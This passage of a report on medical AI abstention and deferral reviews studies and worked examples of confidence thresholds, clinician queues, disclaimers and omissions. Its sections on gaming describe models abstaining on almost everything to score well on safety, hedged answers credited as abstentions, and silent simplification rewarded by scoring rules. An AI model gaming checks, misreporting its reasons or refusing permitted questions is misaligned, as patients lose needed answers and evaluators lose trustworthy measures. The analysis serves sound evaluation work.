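The paper's reported gain in AUROC doesn't show how often the system chose correctly between clarifying and abstaining. In practice, it is easy to choose the wrong one. Many of the unreadable eyes in the Indian screening study had cataracts, and a second photograph may be no clearer than the first if the cataract caused the blur.

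*Med-CAM* (Halevy, Ghate and colleagues, 2025) tested follow-up questions on 1,272 exam-style cases. A simulated patient first revealed only basic details, such as age, sex and main complaint. A second model played the doctor and rated its own confidence from 0 to 1. If the rating was below 0.8, it put off answering and asked another question, up to a limit of ten. The four models tested were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

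In the most elaborate version, the model reconsidered its answer and reviewed how its confidence had changed. Using this version, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was right in 64.3% of the cases it answered when it could decline, and in 50.6% when it had to answer every case. A basic version without confidence scores was right in 40.3%.

The follow-up questions seem to have added almost nothing. When the same model had to answer every case on its first turn, it was right 50.2% of the time, and none of the other three models did better on the last turn than on the first. The missing facts should have helped, because in earlier tests GPT-4 got about 80% of such cases right with the full details and 42% without them. The models probably asked for the wrong facts or made poor use of the replies. In one example, a woman had back pain and was losing feeling in her legs. The model asked about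 recent injuries, but her record had no information about them.

Halevy and colleagues also report 90% accuracy, but for a version of the model that asked no questions. They chose the confidence cut-off that gave the best accuracy on the same cases, as long as the model still answered a few of them. At a slightly lower cut-off, the model answered 39 cases, and the published breakdown implies it got 22 right, or 56%.

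Yang and Wu gave Qwen the same 200 patient states twice to measure the effect of letting a model ask for more information. The first time, it could only diagnose or abstain. The second time, it could also ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Outcome | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
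| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The extra options prevented 14 of the original 32 wrong diagnoses but introduced 12 new ones. They also eliminated 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses and added only 16. Wrong diagnoses fell by 7 when all the evidence was available, so they must have risen by 5 when facts were missing. Much of the apparent safety gain may therefore come from Qwen requesting facts that didn't exist instead of giving a diagnosis. The numbers are small, and the net drop of 2 wrong diagnoses could easily be due to chance.

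For now, a fixed list of questions for each common topic seems safer than letting a small model choose its own. The designer of a dosing tool already knows that a child's weight matters and can include a question about it.

### Deferring under an error limit

A system that defers needs a rule for choosing which cases to answer. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes one, StratCP, which builds on conformal prediction. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, StratCP limits the error rate among the definite answers.

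A hospital first sets a limit, such as 5%, and supplies past cases with confirmed diagnoses. StratCP uses these cases to estimate how many predictions above a given score are wrong. Suppose that 200 past predictions scored above 0.9 and 8 of them were wrong, an error rate of 4%. Another 100 scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and 16 of those were wrong, so the error rate for everything above 0.8 is 8%. The cut-off then has to lie somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9. (The real method works with a statistical test for each patient, so that the limit holds on average for new patients.)

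StratCP refers patients below the cut-off to a clinician, with a list of possible diagnoses that should include the true one 95% of the time. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a list calibrated on all patients could omit the true diagnosis too often. StratCP therefore calibrates the list only on past patients whom the same rule would have deferred. It can also favour related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages of one eye disease, which are easier for a clinician to act on than unrelated ones.

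In a test on 39 eye conditions with a 5% limit on the error rate, StratCP acted on about 119 patients with an error rate of 4.8%. Standard conformal prediction acted on about 98, with an error rate of 4.0%. The difference in safety was clearer in identifying brain tumours with a particular mutation, where the standard method had an error rate of 9.6%, nearly twice the limit, and StratCP had 4.6%. A version for models that read health records, also called *Act or Defer*, reports the largest gains on rarer and higher-stakes outcomes.

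These are the developers' own results. Like other conformal guarantees, the limit holds only on average and only while new patients resemble past cases.

### Why the better-scoring algorithm cleared fewer patients

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, set separate requirements for flagging patients as having a disease and for clearing them. A hospital might require that at least 95% of the patients the software flags have the disease, and that at least 99% of those it clears do not. Patients whose scores meet neither requirement fall into a "gray zone", and a human must review them.

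Kim and colleagues applied this method to 1,000 mammography cases and two algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for cancer screening. The first algorithm had a higher AUROC than the second (92.8% vs. 88.2%). But when the researchers allowed no missed cancers, the first algorithm could rule out cancer in only 167 patients, compared with 290 for the second. Under requirements looser than 95%, the first algorithm's gray zone shrank faster.

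This reversal can happen because AUROC depends on how an algorithm ranks all the patients, while a rule that allows no missed cancers depends only on the cancer patient with the lowest score. The software can clear only the people who scored below that patient. One unusual cancer with a very low score can therefore make an algorithm useless for this purpose, however well it ranks everyone else.

The comparison also rests on one cancer per algorithm, so a different thousand patients might reverse it again. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cut-offs this strict depend on few cases and may be unstable. Even if a hospital checked 290 new patients below the cut-off and found no cancer, the true rate could still be about 1%. Kim and colleagues call the first algorithm "operationally less safe", but neither algorithm missed a cancer in the cleared group, and the first only left more work for the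 radiologists.

### What happens when the queue outgrows the staff?

Kim and colleagues also worked out the best policy for a hospital that considers any missed cancer unacceptable. The software cleared nobody and sent every patient to a human except those it was most certain had cancer. This policy is safe only if the hospital has enough radiologists.

Suppose an advice line gets 30 questions an hour, day and night, and the nurse on duty can settle 5 an hour on average. If the system defers 20% of questions, 6 an hour reach the nurse, and the queue grows by about one person every hour until somebody gives up or the operator adds staff. Waits can be long even when the nurse keeps up. If λ is the number of deferred questions per hour and μ is the number that the nurse can settle, a standard formula for random arrivals and handling times gives

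average wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

Deferring 10% of questions gives an average wait of 18 minutes, and deferring 15% gives 108 minutes. A designer who raises the confidence threshold slightly can make the wait too long for deferral to be useful. The real waits would probably be longer, because deferred questions are harder than average and take more time. A long wait doesn't guarantee a good answer either. In the mammography study, radiologists also struggled with the cases in the gray zone.

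One remedy is to cap the number of cases the system defers to a human. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) did this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* for software that detects animals in wildlife photographs, deferring 1% of them. The cap keeps the workload predictable, but the software must then label some images that a human would have labelled better. Those errors matter much less in wildlife photographs than they would in a medical or emergency system.

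In medicine, a longer queue justifies lowering the threshold somewhat, because waiting is part of the harm from withholding an answer. If a wrong answer does 100 units of harm and the wait raises the harm of no answer from 5 to 20, Chow's rule lowers the threshold from 95% to 80%. But the system still shouldn't guess at doses because a nurse is busy. It should give the safe first step, state the expected wait, and name another service that is open. The nurse should take questions in order of how much harm a delay would do. The operator should track waiting times as closely as errors, to know when the line is overloaded.

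### How people act when a system says it has abstained

Tests of deferral often assume that people told that the system has abstained will decide as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, checked this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians.

The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination. Each clinician first handled three cases alone and then six with AI predictions. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software hid the predictions likely to do harm and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

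On the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. This fell to 50% when they saw the AI's predictions. Replacing the predictions with a deferral message recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians who saw the message failed to treat a condition significantly more often than clinicians working alone, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. For acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

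These clinicians had all ticked a box to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the AI had predicted the condition, but the warning evidently wasn't enough. Perhaps they concentrated on the conditions for which the screen still showed a prediction and paid less attention to the blank. The experiment's conditions were also more favorable than real use, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and a real system would show some.

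Bondi and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their wildlife photographs. They showed people images on which the AI had deferred, and varied whether they told people about the deferral and whether they showed them the AI's prediction. People did significantly better when they knew that the AI had deferred but couldn't see its prediction. Being told may have prompted them to look harder. They had only one question to answer about each image, so there was no other prediction on the screen to distract them.

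A clinical system that withholds a prediction should therefore at least display a message such as "No prediction for heart failure. This does not make heart failure less likely." It could also suggest what to check next. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) describes a framework from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that would request specific tests or recommend a specialist when a model's confidence exceeds the evidence. The researchers are introducing it to clinicians in a Boston-area hospital system, but Shryock reports no results yet. StratCP's lists of possible diagnoses might also help, or they might distract clinicians from diagnoses that aren't listed, but neither experiment tested a list.

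### Have disclaimers disappeared?

The most familiar thing to offer instead of an answer, or alongside one, is a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor". Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 health questions, three times each, to models released from 2022 to 2025. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 0.97% for those released in 2025.

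The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rate also fell across OpenAI's later models, from 16.5% for GPT-4 to 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. The figures for medical images are less reliable. Sharma and colleagues give an average of 1.05% for 2025, but report rates of 26% to 69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on the type of image. Including Gemini would raise the average for the four models to about 10%.

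Even in 2022, disclaimers were often missing where patients most needed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 13.7% of its replies about emergencies and 0.3% of those about medication safety, compared with 80.7% of those about mental health.

Models had largely stopped saying that they were not doctors, but they still advised nearly every patient to see one. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 replies indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. This result is compatible with the decline because Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the model's own limits and excluded advice to see a doctor, while Reis and colleagues rated both on one scale.

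All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions, though a language model rated the referrals, and its agreement with doctors was only moderate for some models. But patients can learn little from simply being told to see a doctor, because nearly every reply included a referral, even when the question wasn't urgent. Two human raters had judged that 77 of the 227 questions needed only self-care or could wait. Only 27 of all the replies lacked a referral, so at least 281 of the 308 replies to those 77 questions, or 91%, included one. Some of these referrals were sensibly conditional, such as advice to see a doctor if the pain gets worse.

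### A message for chest pain

Suppose that somebody types "My chest hurts, what should I do?" and nothing else. A bare disclaimer would be "I am not a doctor. Please consult a healthcare professional." A better message might read:

The system should tell anyone who has chest pain now to ring 911, 112 or their local emergency number immediately, sit down and rest while they wait for help, and not drive themselves to hospital. It should say that it cannot tell whether their heart is causing the pain, and that it does not know their age, when the pain began, or whether they are also sweating, feeling sick or short of breath. It should make clear that they do not need to answer these questions before ringing. If the pain has gone completely and they feel well, the system should tell them to speak to a doctor today, or go to an emergency department if they cannot reach one today. It should tell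 them to ring the emergency number if the pain comes back, and that a normal reading on a watch or a home blood-pressure monitor does not change any of this advice.

The disclaimer is true, but it describes the software rather than the patient. A person with crushing chest pain could follow it by booking an appointment for later in the week. The longer message starts with the most urgent step, so it helps even someone who reads only the first sentence. It then lists the missing facts, which the caller can have ready for the emergency operator. The last part explains what would change the advice and rules out a false reassurance that people may well rely on.

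The reply also deliberately leaves out advice to take aspirin. Emergency operators often recommend it for a suspected heart attack, but whether it is safe depends on allergies and bleeding problems, which the operator can ask about and the system doesn't know.

Some people with a pulled muscle will call the emergency number because of this message. The burden of these calls is limited because the operator can ask the missing questions and doesn't have to send an ambulance. If the user instead types that he is 19 and the pain began when he dropped a barbell on his chest, the system can revise its advice, though the new advice may be no less urgent.

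Reis and colleagues used a five-point scale on which "Please note, I am not a doctor" scores 2 and "Seek medical attention immediately or visit the emergency department" scores 5. The scale records only the strongest referral in a reply. A reply could therefore score 5 without including a number to call or stating the limits of the chatbot's information. Developers who use such a scale should check for those separately.

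## How can a rule to abstain be gamed?

Suppose a medical chatbot receives 1,000 questions. It gets 98% of the 700 easy ones right and 60% of the 300 hard ones. If it answers everything, it gives 134 wrong answers and its accuracy is 86.6%. If it withholds every hard answer, it gives 14 wrong answers and its accuracy on the questions it answers is 98%.

Whether this helps depends on what happens to the people who asked the 300 hard questions. The table shows the total harm if each wrong answer causes 10 units of harm and each abstention causes either 1 or 5.

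| Policy | Accuracy | Coverage | Total harm, abstention costs 1 | Total harm, abstention costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 86.6% | 100% | 1,340 | 1,340 |
| Withhold the hard answers | 98% | 70% | 440 | 1,640 |

The two policies do equal harm when the harm of an abstention is set at 4, the value at which Chow's rule puts the threshold at 60%. Withholding leaves users better off if an abstention does less harm than that, and worse off if it does more. Accuracy is 98% in both cases, so an operator can meet a target for safe answers while leaving its users worse off, even without intending to.

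### Accuracy without coverage

The easiest way to game the rule is to publish the 98% accuracy and leave out the 70% coverage. An evaluator can prevent this with a risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. The system answers the questions it is most confident about first, and the evaluator recalculates the error rate as coverage increases. In the example, the error rate is 2% at 70% coverage, 8.7% at 85% and 13.4% at 100%. At 90% coverage, the chatbot is 89.6% accurate, so it does worse than a competitor that is 95% accurate at the same coverage, even though the chatbot's published figure of 98% is higher.

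The curve weights all questions equally, so it can still hide a failure to answer urgent ones. Suppose that 50 of the 300 hard questions are urgent, such as a bystander asking how to help someone who has stopped breathing. Abstaining causes 25 units of harm for each of these and 1 unit for each of the other 250. The average is 5, so withholding all 300 answers still leads to a total harm of 1,640. If the chatbot answered only the 50 urgent questions out of the 300, the total would fall to 590, assuming a wrong answer still causes 10 units of harm. Its accuracy would also fall, to 95.5%, so an operator judged on accuracy alone would have a reason not to make the change. Evaluators should report coverage and errors separately for urgent questions.

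### Do ungradable eyes count?

The medical device IDx-DR shows how much a result can depend on which patients are counted. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease that is more than mild, and reports "insufficient image quality" when it can't assess them. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

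Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites. There, 892 people completed the procedures, and the main analysis covered 819 of them. IDx-DR detected the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4%, above the trial's target of 85%. The trial also reported coverage as a main result, with the device giving a result for 96.1% of people who had a usable reference diagnosis.

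The sensitivity figure leaves out 40 people who had no completed reference diagnosis and 33 whose images IDx-DR rejected. Ten of those 33 had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would give a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or 83.2%, below the target. The paper includes a "worst case" of 80.7%, but that covers the 40 people without a reference diagnosis, not the 33 with rejected images.

An analysis that counts the rejected images appeared in 2022, when the FDA cleared version 2.3 with a new image-quality check. The maker had run the old and new versions on images from 850 of the original participants, 203 of whom had the disease. The table's figures come from Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, which reproduces the FDA's public summary.

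| People with the disease | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 171 |
| Disease missed | 25 | 24 |
| No result | 5 | 8 |
| Sensitivity, leaving out "no result" | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Sensitivity, counting "no result" as missed | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Sensitivity, counting "no result" as detected | 87.7% | 88.2% |

The reported sensitivity rose although the new version detected the disease in two fewer people. These differences are far too small to show which version is better, and nothing suggests that the maker changed the quality check to improve its figures. On the first attempt, without eye drops to widen the pupils, the new version produced a result for slightly more people (64.9% versus 62.7%). After eye drops and repeat photographs, both versions produced a result for at least 95%. A clinic with no time for these extra steps should expect coverage closer to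 the first-attempt figure, so evaluators should publish coverage both with and without them.

Which way of counting "no result" is right depends on what happens to the patient next. According to the FDA's 2018 summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, clinics should immediately retest anyone without a result or refer them to an eye-care provider. The new version has three more people with no result and two fewer with a positive one, so it gets more people with the disease to a specialist only if those with no result attend more than two-thirds as often as those with a positive result. Checking this requires following up the people with no result.

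Even the number of rejected patients with the disease is uncertain. The paper reports ten among 33, the 2018 summary reports ten among 38, and the 2022 figures imply five among 31. Sensitivity is 83.2% using the first count, which is below the trial's target, and 85.2% using the last, which is above it. Researchers should decide how to count each outcome before they enrol anyone, and should account for every participant. The maker later funded a study of a handheld version, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. That study is described as preregistered, but enrolment began on 3 March 2023 and the registration is dated 29 March.

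### A perfect score for refusing

A safety score that counts only harmful answers would favour a model that declines questions, even ones it would have answered correctly. Adiniaev and colleagues cite a test of medical misinformation in which one model accepted none of the false claims because it refused almost everything. They also cite a comparison of two models on 250 neurosurgery exam questions with images, in which one declined 102 and the other attempted them all.

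Tests of abstention can have the same weakness, because a model that always abstains gets an abstention recall of 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were called for. They concentrated on recall because precision was generally high. This was reasonable for models whose developers had not trained them to do well on this test. But if a developer trained for recall alone, the model could learn to abstain on every question, and its precision would be 50% on a test where half the questions have answers.

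Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions make this visible. In their study of search, Xie and colleagues found that Hermes3-3B, working without search, had the highest abstention rate of nine models on unanswerable questions, at 60.8%. It also had the lowest accuracy on answerable ones, at 35.0%, and an average of the two scores puts it last. (It is a small model, so some of the low accuracy may reflect poor knowledge and not excessive caution.)

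Evaluators should repeat both measurements whenever a model changes. Adiniaev and colleagues point out that current audits would miss an update that doubled the number of ordinary health questions a model diverts, whereas a similar rise in hallucinations would attract attention. They want audits to report these rates alongside answer quality at every release and update.

### When a caveat counts as an abstention

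A system can also give the dose, add a warning and get credit for abstaining. Most large tests use a second language model to judge whether each reply abstains, so whether this works depends largely on the judge's instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly enough to include "uncertainty or caveats" and partial answers. In their search study, Xie and colleagues also accept "essential caveats", but they require the reply to withhold a direct answer.

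*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a judge prompt adapted from AbstentionBench. Under this prompt, a reply can answer the question as written and still count as an abstention, unless it does so "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty". The prompt also lists "making assumptions" as a form of abstention.

A judge could follow the prompt faithfully and record an abstention for the reply "Assuming your child is of average size for an eight-year-old, give 200 mg, but check with a pharmacist," because it makes an assumption and includes a caveat. Yet the parent of a baby would still have been given a dose meant for an eight-year-old. The researchers used the prompt on maths and science problems, where a stated assumption does no harm, but it would be a poor choice for testing medical advice.

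A judge can have high overall accuracy and still have this problem. Suppose a judge mistakes every hedged dose for an abstention and is right about all other replies. If 5% of replies are hedged doses, the judge is 95% accurate. If a developer then trains a model to score well with this judge, hedged doses will become more common because they earn the same credit as real abstentions. Once they make up half of the replies, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%.

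A better judge would first decide whether the reader could act on the reply without learning the missing fact. If so, the reply is an answer, and the evaluator should score the dose as right or wrong regardless of any warnings around it. A useful conditional reply, such as a table of doses by weight, would still get credit because the parent has to weigh the child before using it. People should also check a sample of only hedged replies, since a random sample may contain too few of them to reveal the error.

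### Legal caution presented as uncertainty

An operator may withhold doses because it fears a lawsuit, but display "There is not enough information here for a safe dose." A parent then looks for information to add, although nothing they add will change the response. It is hard to know how common this is, because a false explanation can have the same wording as a true one.

An auditor can test the system's stated reason for abstaining by supplying the information it lists as missing. Suppose the auditor asks 100 dosing questions without the child's weight, then asks them again with the weight, age and strength of the medicine. If the system withholds 95 answers the first time and 10 the second, the missing facts were probably the reason for most of the abstentions. If it still withholds 93 the second time, they weren't. If the system uses a confidence threshold, the auditor can also check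 its records for answers that were withheld despite meeting the threshold. For example, if the threshold was 95% and the system withheld an answer at 97% confidence, low confidence wasn't the reason.

The model's written working offers a weaker check. In the same study that printed the judge prompt, Xie and colleagues compiled 102 phrases, such as "missing information", that help distinguish a model's working on unanswerable maths problems from its working on answerable ones. They built rules that stop the model when these phrases become unusually frequent. One rule stopped Qwen3-8B on 86% of problems made unanswerable by removing a key number, and on 5% of answerable problems. For DeepSeek-7B the figures were 50% and 6%. An auditor could look for such phrases whenever a system gives missing information as its reason for not answering, but their absence would prove little, and a developer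 could train a model to insert them.

An operator can have a good legal reason to withhold doses, for example if no regulator has approved its product for that use. It should then tell users that it is not permitted to give doses and name a service that is. Anthropic was fairly open about a different motive, the risk of misuse, when it restored Claude Fable 5. Adiniaev and colleagues report that the company acknowledged making its safety margin, which blocks some probably harmless requests, larger than at any earlier launch. Users who know about such restrictions can take a question elsewhere instead of guessing which fact is missing.

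### An average that hides a group

A confidence threshold can improve a system's average accuracy while making its answers less reliable for some patients. Suppose software reads 1,000 X-rays, 900 from a large group of patients and 100 from a small one, and the operator then introduces a threshold.

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it answers everything | 90% | 60% | 87% |
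| Coverage with the threshold | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Accuracy with the threshold | 95.6% | 50% | 91.9% |

In this example, the software withholds 30 answers from the small group, 25 of which would have been right. Most of its errors in this group have high confidence, so they pass the threshold, while many of its correct answers have low confidence and do not.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) looked for this effect in five image and text datasets. In one, a model had to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often drain this fluid through a chest tube, so the model could learn to look for the tube instead. It then did badly on patients who had fluid but no tube or other support device, the group most likely to be undiagnosed and untreated.

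Average accuracy rose in all five collections as the models abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-served group did not always rise. It fell steadily in a task about hair colour. In the X-ray task and two others it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, usually by little. In a task about pairs of sentences it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of the questions. Accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95% in that task, so the gap between the two groups widened from 12 points to 20.

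Jones and colleagues also calculated how the groups would fare if each model gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across the groups at random. The worst-served group would have done better than it did with the real models. Training the models to be about equally accurate for every group before they abstained largely solved the problem, and abstention then helped all the groups. This training requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, and they often don't. The study tested classifiers, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a current chatbot.

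Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. In the IDx-DR trial, 48% of the 73 people left out of the main analysis had cloudy lenses or lenses that the graders couldn't assess, compared with 10% of those included. Black participants made up 47% of the people left out and 28% of those included. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in race between the two sets, but when Black participants are compared with everyone else, the gap is one that chance alone would rarely produce. The device did not cause all of these exclusions, since 40 of the 73 people lacked a reference diagnosis.

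The trial found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but that analysis included only people who got a result, so it couldn't show whether any group was less likely to get one. Evaluators therefore need to report both accuracy and coverage for each group, at the threshold the system will use. They may have to recruit extra people from small groups. The small group in the example has only 70 answers, so if its measured accuracy is 50%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 38% to 62%.

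If raising the threshold lowers accuracy for a group, raising it further for that group could lower accuracy even more. A hospital that found this in its X-ray software would already know which patients have a chest tube, so it would do better to have a radiologist check every "no fluid" result for patients without one.

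## How can a system leave out the hard part of an answer without saying so?

Coverage and selective risk count each whole reply as an answer or an abstention, and each answer as right or wrong. A reply can therefore improve both figures if what it says is accurate, even if it omits the one sentence the patient needed.

*Silent simplification* means leaving out or replacing the difficult part of a question or an answer without telling the user. There seems to be no established literature under that name, so this report uses the term only as a description. Researchers study parts of the problem as omission, information loss or overgeneralisation. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, for example, defines an omission in hospital discharge instructions as important clinical information that the reference text contains, the generated text lacks, and the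 patient needs for safe care. That definition doesn't depend on whether the patient knows that something is missing, which makes a large practical difference because a patient who knows can ask about it.

### One leaflet, four versions

Suppose a leaflet reads: "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Do not take it if you have had a stomach ulcer." Anti-inflammatory painkillers often carry warnings like this because they can make an ulcer bleed. A patient who had an ulcer four years ago but feels fine now gets the information through a chatbot or a translation tool.

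| What the system does | What the patient reads | What the patient does |
|---|---|---|
| Answers an easier question | "The usual dose is one tablet twice a day with food," in reply to "I had an ulcer four years ago. Can I take these?" | Takes the tablets, thinking that the reply allowed for the ulcer |
| Drops a condition | "Take one tablet twice a day with food." | Takes the tablets, with no reason to suspect a warning |
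| Widens a claim beyond its evidence | "These tablets are safe for your stomach if you take them with food." | Takes the tablets, and may ignore stomach pain later |
| Skips what it cannot translate | "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Do not take it if your stomach hurts," in the patient's language | Takes the tablets, because nothing hurts |

The patient takes the tablets in all four cases. Someone who checked each sentence against the leaflet would catch the false claim about safety and might catch the bad translation. The other two replies contain nothing false, so they would pass the check.

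Answering an easier question than the one asked is especially misleading in a conversation. *Managing generative-AI health information resilience* describes how chatbots seem to give individual advice when they repeat a user's details, even though information that is correct in general may be unsafe for that user. If the reply had begun "Since you had an ulcer four years ago, it is sensible to ask", the patient would have been even more certain that the dose was meant for them.

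In the translated leaflet, the system had no good word for "ulcer" and mentioned only the stomach. It could also have left out the whole warning, which would produce the same text as dropping a condition. The patient is less likely to notice, though, because they can't read the original, and the pharmacist who hands over the leaflet may not be able to read the translation.

An open version might read: "Take one tablet twice a day with food. This translation leaves out a warning about a stomach condition. Ask the pharmacist about it before you take the first tablet." The patient still doesn't know that the warning concerns ulcers, but knows that it exists and whom to ask. Even the answers that Claude Fable 5's safeguard cut off midway came with a notice.

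### How a penalty for errors can reward vagueness

A scoring rule meant to encourage abstention can instead encourage a system to simplify its answer without saying so. Suppose an evaluator uses the rule for a 75% confidence threshold, which gives 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and doesn't penalize omissions. A patient who has had an ulcer and takes two other medicines asks a chatbot whether certain tablets are suitable. The chatbot could attempt a full answer, with a 60% chance of being right, or give general advice about the usual dose, with a 95% chance.

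| Reply | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = −0.6 |
| Abstention | 0 |
| Vague answer | 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.8 |

If the chatbot could only answer in full or abstain, the rule would work as intended, and a chatbot that is 60% sure would abstain. But the vague answer scores higher than either of these honest options, so a developer who trains on this score will get a chatbot that discusses the usual dose and doesn't mention the ulcer.

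A heavier penalty doesn't solve this. With a penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer, the vague answer scores zero and the full answer falls to −7, but an even vaguer answer that is right 99% of the time scores 0.8.

A better rule would deduct a point whenever a reply leaves out, without saying so, something that should change what the patient does. The vague answer would then score −0.2, so the chatbot should abstain rather than give it. If it gave the usual dose and added that it could not tell whether the tablets were safe after an ulcer, it would keep its 0.8. That seems fair, since the patient would know what to ask a pharmacist.

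The evaluator should accept only a specific statement of what is missing. A line such as "This may not cover everything" fits any reply, so a model could learn to add it to every reply. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* examines answers about kidney disease in people with diabetes and concludes that generic disclaimers alone are unlikely to reduce the risks from the omissions it found.

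This arithmetic shows that a score can reward omission, but not that such scores caused the omissions in any commercial product.

### What do AI-written notes leave out?

Some of the most detailed counts come from studies of software that writes up medical consultations. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested 18 versions of a note-writing system on the same 25 consultations, producing 450 notes. Fifty doctors compared the notes with the transcripts, looking for sentences in each note that the transcript did not support and relevant sentences in the transcript that the note left out. They called a fault major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

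| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the fault | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major faults | 84 | 286 |
| Major faults per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Comparing the two percentages directly is misleading because they have different denominators. Counted per note, major omissions were about 3.4 times as common as major hallucinations. Omissions were less likely than hallucinations to be major (17% against 44%), but there were nine times as many of them. The true ratio may be smaller, because patients often mention the same fact in several sentences. The totals also include errors from versions of the system that the researchers tried and rejected.

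In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. The comments were mostly positive, but when physicians found inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. They could report only the gaps they noticed, so the real number of gaps was probably higher.

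Clinicians also leave things out. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that clinicians' notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study in Kenya, found that raters judged clinicians' written answers worse than those of language models for omitting critical information. A hospital should therefore compare the software with the notes its staff write now rather than with a perfect note.

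### Why shorter versions please their readers

Patients may prefer a text that omits something from the original. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, 2026) compared plain-language versions of 64 reports from a German clinic for older people at risk of falls. A language model simplified every report, and two doctors each simplified half. Older people without medical training rated the AI versions 17.3 out of 20 on average and the doctors' versions 15.0.

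Two expert reviewers both rated the doctors' versions as more complete. The AI versions were about 40% shorter, and longer texts tended to score higher for completeness, although a statistical model could not separate the effect of length from that of authorship. The older readers' questionnaire did not cover completeness, which they would have had little basis for judging. Patient satisfaction is therefore a poor test for omissions, though the study doesn't show whether the missing details mattered.

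Research on simplified patient leaflets has rarely checked for omissions. Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, reviewed 31 studies of language models that rewrite such material. All 31 measured readability with a formula. Twenty checked whether the rewritten text preserved the facts, but only one specifically assessed omissions, and none asked lay readers whether they understood the result.

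Readability formulas can reward the removal of a warning. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, which 23 of the studies used, estimates the years of schooling that a reader needs:

0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The leaflet about the tablets has 19 words, 22 syllables and two sentences, so its reading grade is about 1.8. Without the ulcer warning, it has 8 words, 9 syllables and one sentence, and its grade falls to 0.8, so it scores as a full school year easier to read.

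Measures of how much information a rewritten text keeps can miss the loss of a crucial warning. Krenn and colleagues describe a study in which 95% of GPT-4's rewritten texts kept at least 75% of the information, compared with 68% of Gemini's. Suppose a leaflet contains four instructions: take one tablet, take it twice a day, take it with food, and don't take it if you've had an ulcer. A version without the ulcer warning would still meet the 75% standard because it keeps three of the four. Their review covers research up to mid-2025, and newer models may well keep more, but the measure would still count all four instructions as equally important.

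### A high similarity score can hide a missing warning

Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, tested similarity scoring as a safeguard. They had GPT-4 rewrite 20 British guidelines for preparing and giving injectable medicines, then used another program to score how similar each new version was to the original. The scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 out of 1. In earlier research, two professional translations of the same sentences scored 0.815 on average.

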